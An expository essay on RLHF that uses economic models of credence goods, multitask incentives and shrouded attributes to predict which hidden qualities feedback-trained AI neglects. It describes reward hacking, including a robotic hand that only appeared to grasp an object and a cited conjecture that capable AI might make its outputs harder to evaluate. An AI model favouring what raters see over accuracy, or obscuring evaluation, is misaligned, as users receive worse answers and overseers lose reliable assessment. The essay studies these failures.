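# Shrouded Attributes and Credence Goods as Models of What Feedback-Trained AI Neglects

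## Feedback training and the qualities a rater can judge

Feedback training adjusts an AI model so that its outputs score higher with raters, or with a model trained to imitate them. A rater is whoever judges outputs for training, whether a paid worker, a user of the product, an expert or another AI model. Developers adopted the method because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or a sensible level of detail, is hard to write down as a rule, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers usually call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces its roots to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

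Such an inference covers only what the chooser can see. Economists have studied this limit for decades in ordinary markets, where a car owner may pay for a new part without knowing whether the old one had failed. They have modeled what sellers do when buyers are in that position, and raters of AI outputs are in a similar one.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her knee has hurt on the stairs for six weeks and asks what to do, and suppose strengthening exercises would help her most. Before feedback training begins, the model behind the chatbot has already learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents, and training on sample conversations has taught it to answer questions rather than merely continue them.

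The developer first samples answers to the same question, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Answer A is a tidy list that recommends rest, ice and a painkiller. Answer B gives the same advice in one dense paragraph and adds exercises near the end. A rater with no medical training reads both and picks A. The record contains the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reason for it.

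From many thousands of such records the developer then fits a reward model, which predicts the output that raters would prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its reading of a question and an answer into a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. It gives each answer a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as an exponential, $p = e^{r}$, lets the score *r* take any value, and the formula becomes

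$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Fitting consists of changing the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the records as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

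In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so the surprising choice changes the parameters more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. For the same reason, a comparison cannot register a fault that both answers share. If A and B had both left out the exercises, even a physiotherapist's choice between them would have carried no information about the omission. The formula treats the rater's choices as a noisy reflection of one underlying strength per answer, and it has no separate term for a quality the rater never perceived.

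In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot's model itself. The model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers repeat the cycle, often with new comparisons, but within each cycle the reward model scores answers in place of the rater. If the records favoured tidy lists, the reward model scores tidy lists highly, whether or not they include the exercises.

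### What current training adds to paid comparisons

Comparisons by paid workers are now one of several sources of training signal. Lambert divides the later training of language models into three kinds: training on sample conversations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. He describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

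Cost explains part of the change. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by a leading AI model costs under a cent. An AI grader can take the paid worker's place. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads a question, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better; the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. Averaging over many comparisons reduces noise but not bias. The rule probably understates human bias about hidden qualities, because lay raters who lack the same knowledge will miss the same things, and averaging their judgments won't correct that.

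Users of a product are another cheap source of feedback. Casper and colleagues expected in 2023 that cost would push companies to collect free judgments from users, and warned that such data could be biased or deliberately corrupted. Unlike a paid worker, the user with the sore knee will find out whether the pain goes away, but a rating she gives when she first reads the answer can't reflect that.

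A rubric, by contrast, changes what the rater is asked by providing a list of criteria, often written for one question. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *Beyond Score Prediction*, a 2026 paper on essay feedback, gives each item a positive weight and a mark of one or zero, then combines them into the reward. A rubric for the knee question might check whether an answer lists warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 5), recommends strengthening exercises (5), says how long recovery may take (3) and is concise (1). An answer that meets every criterion except the exercises earns 9 of 14 points, or 64 per cent. Without the exercise item, the same answer would earn 9 of 9. The rubric can give the grader expert knowledge it might lack, but only on the items that somebody thought to write down. Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to write the rubric, with between 7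 and 20 items and a reference answer for guidance, so the criteria may not come from a human expert.

Outcome checks test whether an output solves the problem, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. They make training less dependent on a reader's impressions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward models built on preferences, which apply almost anywhere but are opaque, and checkable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. No such program exists for advice about a knee, for example. Where a check does exist, it covers only one quality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer must still decide whether to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness.

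Developers therefore combine signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using outcome checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions beat using either signal alone. It also describes a system that applies a rubric to the intermediate steps of correct answers to distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. These additions widen what training can reward, but somebody or something must still be able to judge the quality in question.

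### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) separated search goods, whose qualities a buyer can determine before purchase, from experience goods, whose qualities a buyer learns only by using them. Clothes are a standard example of a search good, and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which a buyer cannot reliably judge even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after the repair is finished and paid for.

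A single product usually has all three kinds of quality, so it is more exact to classify qualities than goods. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020) borrows an example from the legal scholar Ariel Katz. A shopper can see that a can looks like a can of tuna, and learns by eating the contents whether they taste like tuna. But the shopper has to trust that they are tuna and not a good imitation.

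*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two situations that the word "credence" covers. In the first, customers can observe the benefit they got but do not know which treatment they needed. In the second, they know what they want but cannot observe whether they received it, as with electricity from a low-emissions plant. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes the first situation in repair shops, where the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. An AI answer can have credence qualities of both sorts, and the missing exercises are an example of the first. A statement that the answer follows current medical guidelines may be an example of the second, for a reader who cannot check it.

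Applied to the knee answer, the classes look like this:

| Quality of the answer | Class | Lay rater, on reading it | User, some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear layout | Search | Can judge it | Could judge it from the start |
| Whether the advice worked | Experience | Cannot judge it | Can judge it roughly, by the pain |
| Whether it omitted a better option | Credence | Cannot judge it | Still cannot judge it |

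The word "roughly" is necessary in the second row because a sore knee may get better by itself, so relief after following the advice is weak evidence that the advice helped.

The column for the rater shows how feedback training differs from a market. Someone who buys a bad wine can choose another bottle next time, which gives the seller a reason to care about taste. A paid rater doesn't use the answer being rated, so experience qualities are as invisible as credence qualities at the moment of judgment, unless the developer collects results later or has an outcome check. The class of a quality also depends on who is judging. Katyal and Kesari note that a label can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, and a physiotherapist reading the two answers would see the missing exercises at once.

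Raters can also miss flaws that are visible in principle. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time and could have found the errors with enough care. In other cases the flaw is hidden from the raters. Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. Its raters could not have seen the gap between the hand and the object, because they judged flat images of a three-dimensional scene.

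### Rater, user, developer and model

Applying these classes to AI training is an inference, and it requires care about who corresponds to the buyer and who to the seller. In the simplest market, the buyer chooses, pays and lives with the result, while the seller decides on quality and keeps the profit, but feedback training divides each of these roles among more than one party.

The rater who chooses between answers is seldom the person who relies on them. A paid worker who prefers a tidy list of advice for a sore knee usually doesn't have the sore knee, and Casper and colleagues note that paying workers per example gives them a reason to hurry. The user, who may pay for the product, often has no say in the comparison, although users can also rate answers themselves.

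On the seller's side of the comparison, the developer hires the raters, writes their instructions, chooses which signals to combine, and earns the revenue. The model produces the answers but receives no money. The algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent, and this does not require the model to want a high score or to know what it has left out, whereas a garage that skips a repair normally knows it has. The market comparison therefore assumes that the score shapes the model's behaviour roughly as revenue shapes a seller's, and that selection by score can produce the same pattern as a seller's calculation. It does not assume that developers want to hide anything. They often lose when a hidden fault comes out, and they pay raters to find faults, although finding more of them costs more.

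Feedback training may leave some qualities of an AI's output unimproved, and three bodies of economic theory might help predict which ones. A hidden quality is one that matters to the user of an output but has little or no effect on the rater's judgment. The first theory concerns shrouding, in which a seller conceals a product feature that would cost almost nothing to reveal, so that some buyers ignore it. The second concerns salience, the degree to which a difference between options draws attention and so gets extra weight in a choice. The third concerns credence goods, which are sold by experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. All three were developed for markets in which sellers set prices and customers can go elsewhere. They are useful here only if they predict which particular qualities training will neglect, beyond the general expectation that people get what they reward.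 If hidden qualities turn out to improve as fast as visible ones, the comparison with markets is of little use.

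## Why training gives up what the score leaves out

Employers face a version of the same problem when they can measure only part of what they want from a worker. A school that ties teachers' pay to test scores rewards the skills in the test, and critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when the critics are right. In most earlier economic models, the worker had a single task, so a stronger reward led to more work. When the worker has several tasks, a reward also shifts attention from one task to another.

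In their model a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Suppose a teacher has two tasks, basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and nobody can measure the thinking. The best reward per unit of measured basic skills is then

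$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The denominator lowers the reward when teachers dislike risk (*r*) and test scores are noisy ($\sigma_1^2$). The argument about neglect is in the numerator. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the amount by which effort on task 2 raises the cost of further effort on task 2. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is therefore how much effort teachers take away from thinking skills for each extra unit they put into basic skills. If both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, test scores have no noise and the ratio is 0.6, the school should pay 0.4 per unit instead of 1. If the ratio is minus 0.6, it should pay 1.6.

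Economists call two tasks substitutes when $C_{12}$ is positive and complements when it is negative. Rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one only if the two are substitutes, usually because both use the same limited resource, such as the teacher's hours. In the extreme case, where the worker cares only about total effort, any reward for the measured task leads the worker to put no effort into the other.

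Holmstrom and Milgrom use this extreme to explain why home builders rarely get a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the completion date but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of that care, the best contract pays a flat sum, even when the builder is indifferent to risk. The result depends on their assumption that the builder will work carefully up to a point without any bonus.

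### Polish and accuracy

A small calculation shows how the effect might look in feedback training. Suppose a chatbot divides ten units of effort between visible polish, *x*, and hidden accuracy, *y*. The answer's true value to the user is $2\sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{y}$, where the square roots mean that each further unit adds less than the last. The rater scores it as $2\sqrt{x} + 2w\sqrt{y}$, where *w* is the fraction of accuracy's true value that the score counts.

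Training that maximises the score moves effort until one more unit raises the score equally in either use:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = w^2 x$$

| Weight on accuracy, *w* | Polish, *x* | Accuracy, *y* | True value | Loss against the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8.94 | none |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 8.49 | 5 per cent |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 29 per cent |

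Because the weight is squared, halving it cuts effort on accuracy to a quarter of the effort on polish. With *w* at 0.5, moving from an even split to (8, 2) raises the score from 6.71 to 7.07, so the rater would see an improvement. Effort on accuracy drops by 60 per cent in the second row, but total value drops by only 5 per cent, so an overall measure of quality could look good even if one part of it had fallen sharply.

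These losses are measured against the best use of the same ten units, so they don't imply a decline over time. If the budget grows to 25 units and *w* stays at 0.5, accuracy gets 5 units, as much as it had under the ideal division of ten. A hidden quality with some weight in the score can therefore get too little effort and still improve from one generation of models to the next, but a larger budget doesn't help a quality with zero weight.

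### When the score omits a quality altogether

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that last case without a worker or a cost of effort. It describes the world by *L* attributes, all of which a person values, and gives an AI system a score that depends on only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible. Increasing any attribute brings the world closer to that limit, and once it is reached, one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

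"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would allow a scored one to be raised, which would increase the score, so optimisation could not yet have settled. This need not be disastrous, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster, in which every score that omits an attribute eventually drives utility to a chosen level or below, however low that level is. This happens whichever optimisation method the system uses. First, the set of possible states of the world that are at least as good as the chosen level must be compact. Here, this means that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute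 must be able to fall low enough. If the compactness condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete score and a path on which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but score only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards the scored pair, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls, and if no attribute can go below zero, it ends at about 14.1, lower than it started. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes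 a similar rise and fall in language-model training.

How much of this applies to an AI answer depends on how low the hidden quality can fall. In the polish example, accuracy can't fall below zero, and the answer is still worth 6.32 at that point. Leaving the exercises out of advice for a sore knee only makes the advice less useful, but false advice about when to see a doctor could do harm that good layout can't make up for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume the trade-off itself rather than deriving it from anything about AI systems.

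Their theorem also concerns a system that optimises one fixed score indefinitely. They show that a person who keeps replacing the score, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most, can make steady gains if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Developers do something similar when they stop training and collect new comparisons. In the model, however, the person sees the whole state of the world before choosing the next score. A rater who cannot tell that the exercises are missing has no reason to ask for them in the next round.

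Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training directly. Reward hacking is the researchers' term for getting a high score without serving the purpose behind it. Wang and Huang assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers fewer of them than exist, that training does respond to evaluation, and that effort is finite. If the true weight of quality *i* is $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the model behaves as if the weight were

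$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between zero and one, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour, rather than any regard for the true objective that the model has already acquired. From these assumptions, Wang and Huang prove that the model puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than it would under the ideal division of the same budget, and that true value falls short as a result. The ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which they call the distortion index, ranks the qualities by how much training will favour them if all take equal effort to produce. Developers could estimate the index before releasing a model, because they can compute how a reward model's score responds to a change in its input, which an employer cannot do with a manager's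 opinion of a worker.

The polish example is the special case in which the evaluation gives polish its proper weight and omits accuracy. Then *w* equals $1-\lambda$, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 produces the division (8, 2). An "inevitable" loss can still be small. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.1 per cent of the best attainable value.

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns models that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. They also assume that pairs of tools create new qualities, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input to the other, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers tends to zero. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, and the developer can afford five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 50 checks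 for 55 qualities, but with 100 tools there are 500 checks for 5,050.

The step from coverage to harm is weaker. Wang and Huang claim that the distortion grows as coverage shrinks and cite their first proposition, but that proposition establishes only that some loss exists. Their count also treats all qualities alike, although many pairs of tools may hardly matter. They reject the suggestion that one overall score could cover everything, on the grounds that a single number evaluates only one dimension. This does not fit their own set-up, because the true value in the polish example is a single number and training on it gives the ideal division. Coverage depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that above some level of capability an AI system would spend effort on making its outputs harder to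 evaluate.

### What stands in for effort

A teacher has a fixed number of hours. It is less obvious which resource is limited for a language model, and the possible answers lead to different predictions.

The simplest reason is length. Readers tolerate only so many words, so a sentence of reassurance takes the place of one about exercises. This makes completeness and friendliness substitutes in a short answer. Length explains little about why training would give up accuracy, because a true sentence is seldom longer than a false one.

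Wang and Huang treat computation as the model's limited budget, and assume that formatting uses little of it and factual accuracy uses a lot. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, also treat the computation a model may use while answering as its budget, though they study prompting, not training. This assumption suits models that reason at length before they answer, since they can use the computation to check facts or to reword. It suits quick replies less well, because a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for a false word as for a true one. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan add a separate limit on which combinations of qualities a model can produce at all. For instance, some models may be unable to avoid inventing facts without getting worse at something else. More computation would not remove this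 limit.

A third possibility is that some qualities are easier to learn than others. A model can pick up a habit of using bullet points from few examples, but getting medical details right takes knowledge that comparisons between answers hardly supply. Wang and colleagues list a penalty for drifting from the starting model among the standard defences against over-optimising a score. This penalty might limit how much the model can change, with easy habits using up the allowed change first. Such a limit can explain why an unscored quality stays where it was, but not why it would get worse, since leaving a quality alone requires no change. An unscored quality would decline only if it competed with the scored ones for something the model already uses in full, such as words or computation, or if it were linked to them in some other way.

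Training can change how common a hidden quality is even when effort plays no role. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats feedback training as a reweighting of the outputs a model could already produce, in which higher-scoring outputs become exponentially more likely. On this view, a hidden quality becomes rarer if the answers raters like tend to lack it, and more common if they tend to have it.

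Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers about sore knees mention exercises, and that half of the answers are tidy and half are dense. The raters ignore exercises, and training makes each tidy answer four times as likely relative to each dense one.

| Tidy answers that mention exercises | Dense answers that mention exercises | Share of all answers before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 28 per cent |
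| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 52 per cent |

The multitask model predicts a loss of hidden quality whenever the budget is tight. Reweighting predicts a loss, no change or a gain, depending on how the hidden quality correlates with the score. A developer could measure that correlation before training by having someone who can recognise the hidden quality examine a sample of answers. Reweighting is probably the better description of light training. Under heavier training, the AI starts to produce answers that were once very rare, and the correlation among its ordinary answers may not hold among those.

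### Hidden qualities that improve anyway

In both views, a hidden quality can improve even if it isn't itself rewarded. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this happens when tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier. A teacher who has drilled grammar, for example, may find it easier to teach good writing. The teacher still needs some reason to teach it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers care somewhat about thinking skills without being paid for them.

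A quality the score leaves out can benefit more directly when the same work also produces one the score rewards. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning that makes an answer both more coherent and more accurate. Accuracy then "free-rides" on effort that the score rewards for coherence. They hold that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as the overlap is imperfect.

The distortion can be much smaller if work on polish also improves accuracy. In the earlier example, the rater gives accuracy no weight, so all ten units of work go to polish. They still do if each unit of polish also produces 0.3 units of accuracy, but accuracy now gets 3 units. True value is 9.79, against 9.86 for the best possible division, so the loss is below 1 per cent, compared with 29 per cent before.

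Whether training preserves a quality that raters can't see may depend on how the model produces the qualities they reward. Raters who like a week-by-week recovery plan may be unknowingly rewarding its exercises, because the plan has to fill the weeks with something. Rewarding a confident tone doesn't reward accuracy in the same way, since a model can sound sure of a false statement as easily as of a true one. The unseen qualities most at risk would be those that compete with visible ones for space or computation and take mostly different work to produce.

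### Nursing-home report cards

The clearest field evidence that partial measurement shifts quality from one dimension to another comes from American nursing homes. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing comparable figures on some aspects of each home's care, under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the reported dimensions and deteriorated on the unreported ones. Demand became sensitive to the published figures, which gave the homes a motive to favour what was reported. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have reallocated those resources rather than saved money.

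A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives the design and magnitudes for a related comparison. The agency started the policy in six pilot states in April 2002 and extended it to the whole country that November. Lu used 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, some before the policy began and some after, in pilot states and elsewhere. Lu could then compare the change in the pilot states with the change in states that the policy had not yet reached. Inspectors check roughly 190 items and issue a citation for each one below the minimum standard, so the citations record quality on matters the published figures left out.

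Among the reported measures, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, or 22 per cent of its average. The share confined to bed also fell significantly. Three others, on daily activities, moving about and depression, did not change significantly. Lu notes that some of these are very hard to improve, so publishing a measure was not always enough to improve it. Meanwhile, total citations rose by 1.2 per inspection. Nonprofit homes responded much as commercial ones did.

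Citations rose for residents' quality of life and for administration. They hardly changed for unreported items in what inspectors classify as quality of care, the category that nearly all the published figures concerned. Lu tentatively suggests that unreported care items partly complement the published ones, because some of the same work improves both, and that this offsets the competition for nurses' time. On this account, the other categories are only substitutes, competing for that time. Stricter inspectors in the pilot states might also explain the increase, but a general tightening should have raised citations for care as well.

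These results don't show that residents were worse off overall. Lu warns that the reported dimensions may be the ones that matter most to residents' health, in which case the homes had put limited resources to better use. Unlike language models, nursing homes also have managers who can read the list of published measures and plan around it. The difference between categories is the result that carries over most naturally to language models, because it depends more on shared work and resources than on anyone's intentions.

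Measurement can also cover only some of the time. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection on several core dimensions, but that nearly all of these responses disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, but they were a poor guide to a home's quality on an ordinary day.

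## Shrouded attributes and why competition can leave them hidden

A federal agency published the nursing homes' scores, but in most markets sellers decide what to reveal. A well-known argument in economics implies that they will end up revealing everything, even if no regulator makes them.

Suppose hotels charge fees on arrival that range evenly from nothing to $20, and travellers know the range but can't see any particular hotel's fee. They expect a silent hotel to charge about $10, so every hotel with a fee below $10 gains by publishing it. Travellers then expect a silent hotel to charge about $15, and the hotels with fees below $15 publish too. This continues until only the hotels with the highest fees have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unraveling. It happens only if publishing costs little and is believable, and if travellers draw a conclusion from silence.

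Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), asked why so many sellers hide prices they could reveal for almost nothing. Over the life of an inkjet printer, the ink cost ten times as much as the machine, but in a survey they cite, only 3 per cent of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other fact about the printer, though the company could have moved it closer for almost nothing.

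### Buyers who do not think about the add-on

They answer that some buyers draw no conclusion from silence because they never think about the hidden price. In the model, a fraction $\alpha$ of buyers are myopic in this sense. The rest are sophisticated and correctly assume that a hidden price is high.

Each firm first sets a price for a base good, such as a hotel room, and another for an add-on, such as parking. It also decides whether to advertise the add-on price, which it can do for free. Buyers then choose a firm. Those who know about the add-on can arrange in advance to do without it, which takes effort *e*. Finally, everyone sees the add-on price, and those who made no arrangements pay it. The add-on price can't go above a ceiling, $\bar{p}$, because customers would leave or complain, or because the law forbids it. The ceiling is higher than *e*. If any firm advertises the add-on, some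 myopic buyers notice and then behave like sophisticated ones towards every firm.

A firm that charges the ceiling price sells the add-on only to myopic buyers and earns $\alpha\bar{p}$ per customer on average. If it charges *e* instead, everyone buys the add-on and the firm earns *e*. Hiding is therefore a stable outcome when

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar{p}}$$

Above this threshold, no firm gains by being the first to reveal its add-on price, although for part of the range open pricing is also stable. Perfect competition still eliminates profits. If the base good costs *c* to supply and the add-on costs nothing, firms sell the base good below cost, at $c - \alpha\bar{p}$, which returns everything they earn from the add-on to buyers.

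### The honest hotel

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the result with two hotel chains. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and each guest spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service. For simplicity, they assume these extras cost Hilton nothing. No guest thinks about the extras when booking. Competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80, because the extras bring in the other $20.

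A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and advertises what Hilton's guests really pay. Suppose every guest sees the advertisement and believes it. A guest who now understands Hilton's prices can avoid the extras for $10 worth of trouble, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. Her total cost at Hilton is then $90, which is less than Transparent's $100, so she books at Hilton.

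Transparent could win her only by charging $90 or less, which is at least $10 below its costs. Hilton is also worse off, since it now gets $80 for a room that costs $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Informing a customer helps her but makes her less profitable, so neither her own hotel nor its rival has a reason to do it, even if doing so costs nothing.

In the basic example, every guest starts out myopic. *Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, adds guests who are aware of the extras from the start. These guests take the cheap room and avoid the extras, so hotels have to charge more for rooms to break even.

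| Guests who overlook the extras | Room price when hotels hide extras | Total paid by a guest who overlooks them | Total cost to an aware guest, with $10 of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $80 | $100 | $90 |
| 75 per cent | $85 | $105 | $95 |
| 25 per cent | $95 | $115 | $105 |

An honest hotel needs $100 per guest to cover its costs, so it can attract informed guests only when the last column is above $100. This happens when the share of guests who overlook the extras is below 10/20, or half. If only a quarter overlook them, a hotel could openly charge $95 for the room and $9 for the extras, undercutting the $105 and making $4 a guest, so the extras would not stay hidden.

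Above the threshold, a campaign that taught only a quarter of guests about the extras would raise what the other guests pay from $100 to $105. The newly informed guests would be better off than the uninformed, but each would spend $10 of effort avoiding extras that cost the hotel nothing to provide.

Customers can also learn about hidden fees by paying them. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers incur fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account, and they expect any particular hidden fee to fade over time. Hidden fees can still persist in the market, because new customers arrive, old ones forget and firms invent new fees.

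### Shipping, sales tax and ticket fees

The model requires a large share of buyers to ignore a hidden cost when they choose. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, tested this in online auctions, using field and natural experiments in which both the shipping charge and its disclosure varied. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, which wouldn't happen if bidders cut their bids by the full amount. But sellers with low shipping charges earned more by disclosing them. Bidders who saw no charge may have expected one, as the unraveling argument assumes, without lowering their bids enough to cover the high ones.

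An earlier working paper with the same main title, by Hossain and Morgan, found that the split between item price and shipping charge stopped affecting revenue once buyers could plainly see the shipping charge. Sellers' revenues also seem to have risen after eBay began to display that charge. The auctions therefore support the assumption that some buyers are inattentive better than they support the prediction that sellers profit from hiding charges.

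American supermarkets usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the register. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) attached tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in one Californian store, where the tax was 7.375 per cent. Over three weeks, sales of these products fell by about 8 per cent relative to untagged products in the same aisle and to toiletries in two nearby stores. A price rise equal to the tax would normally cut sales of these goods by roughly 7 to 11 per cent, so most shoppers had apparently been ignoring the tax. The chain's managers had expected to lose sales and had asked the researchers to avoid their best-selling products.

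In a survey, the median shopper knew whether sales tax applied to seven products out of eight. Chetty and colleagues conclude that people knew what was taxable but looked at the posted price when they chose. The 750 new tags might themselves have put customers off, so the researchers also compared changes in state taxes on beer between 1970 and 2003. Increases in excise tax, which shops include in the posted price, reduced beer consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax.

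The largest of these experiments took place on StubHub, a ticket resale website. In August 2015 the company showed half of several million visitors the full price from the start, and the other half its fee of about 15 per cent only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21 per cent more. They were 14 per cent more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5 per cent more, often on seats nearer the stage. Fewer than a quarter went back from checkout to look for something cheaper. Even people with ten or more earlier visits spent 15 per cent more when the fee came late, so experience seems to have weakened the effect but not removed it.

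Hiding a fee until checkout doesn't always pay. The later version of the paper, by Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), contrasts StubHub with a large German cinema that hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers began a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out.

In January 2014, StubHub began including all fees in its listed prices because its research indicated that buyers wanted transparency. Few competitors followed. According to Marketplace's *StubHub gets snubbed after publishing full prices* (2015), StubHub lost market share, and some ticket brokers said their business there dropped by as much as half. One broker described buyers who saw a ticket for $100 on StubHub and for $80 or $90 everywhere else. After the 2015 experiment, the company went back to adding fees at the end. Full prices were no longer the default,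 but visitors could still select them from a menu (Hamilton, 2015, *Why StubHub is tacking on ticket fees again*).

The curse of debiasing can't explain what happened to StubHub, because ticket buyers couldn't avoid the fee and so had no bargain to exploit at the other sites. The simpler explanation is that StubHub revealed its own fees without teaching buyers about its rivals' fees. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, one firm's advertisement makes customers look for extras at every firm, an assumption that favors the firm that discloses. StubHub's buyers seem to have compared its full price with its rivals' partial prices.

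### When the worse product is safer to sell

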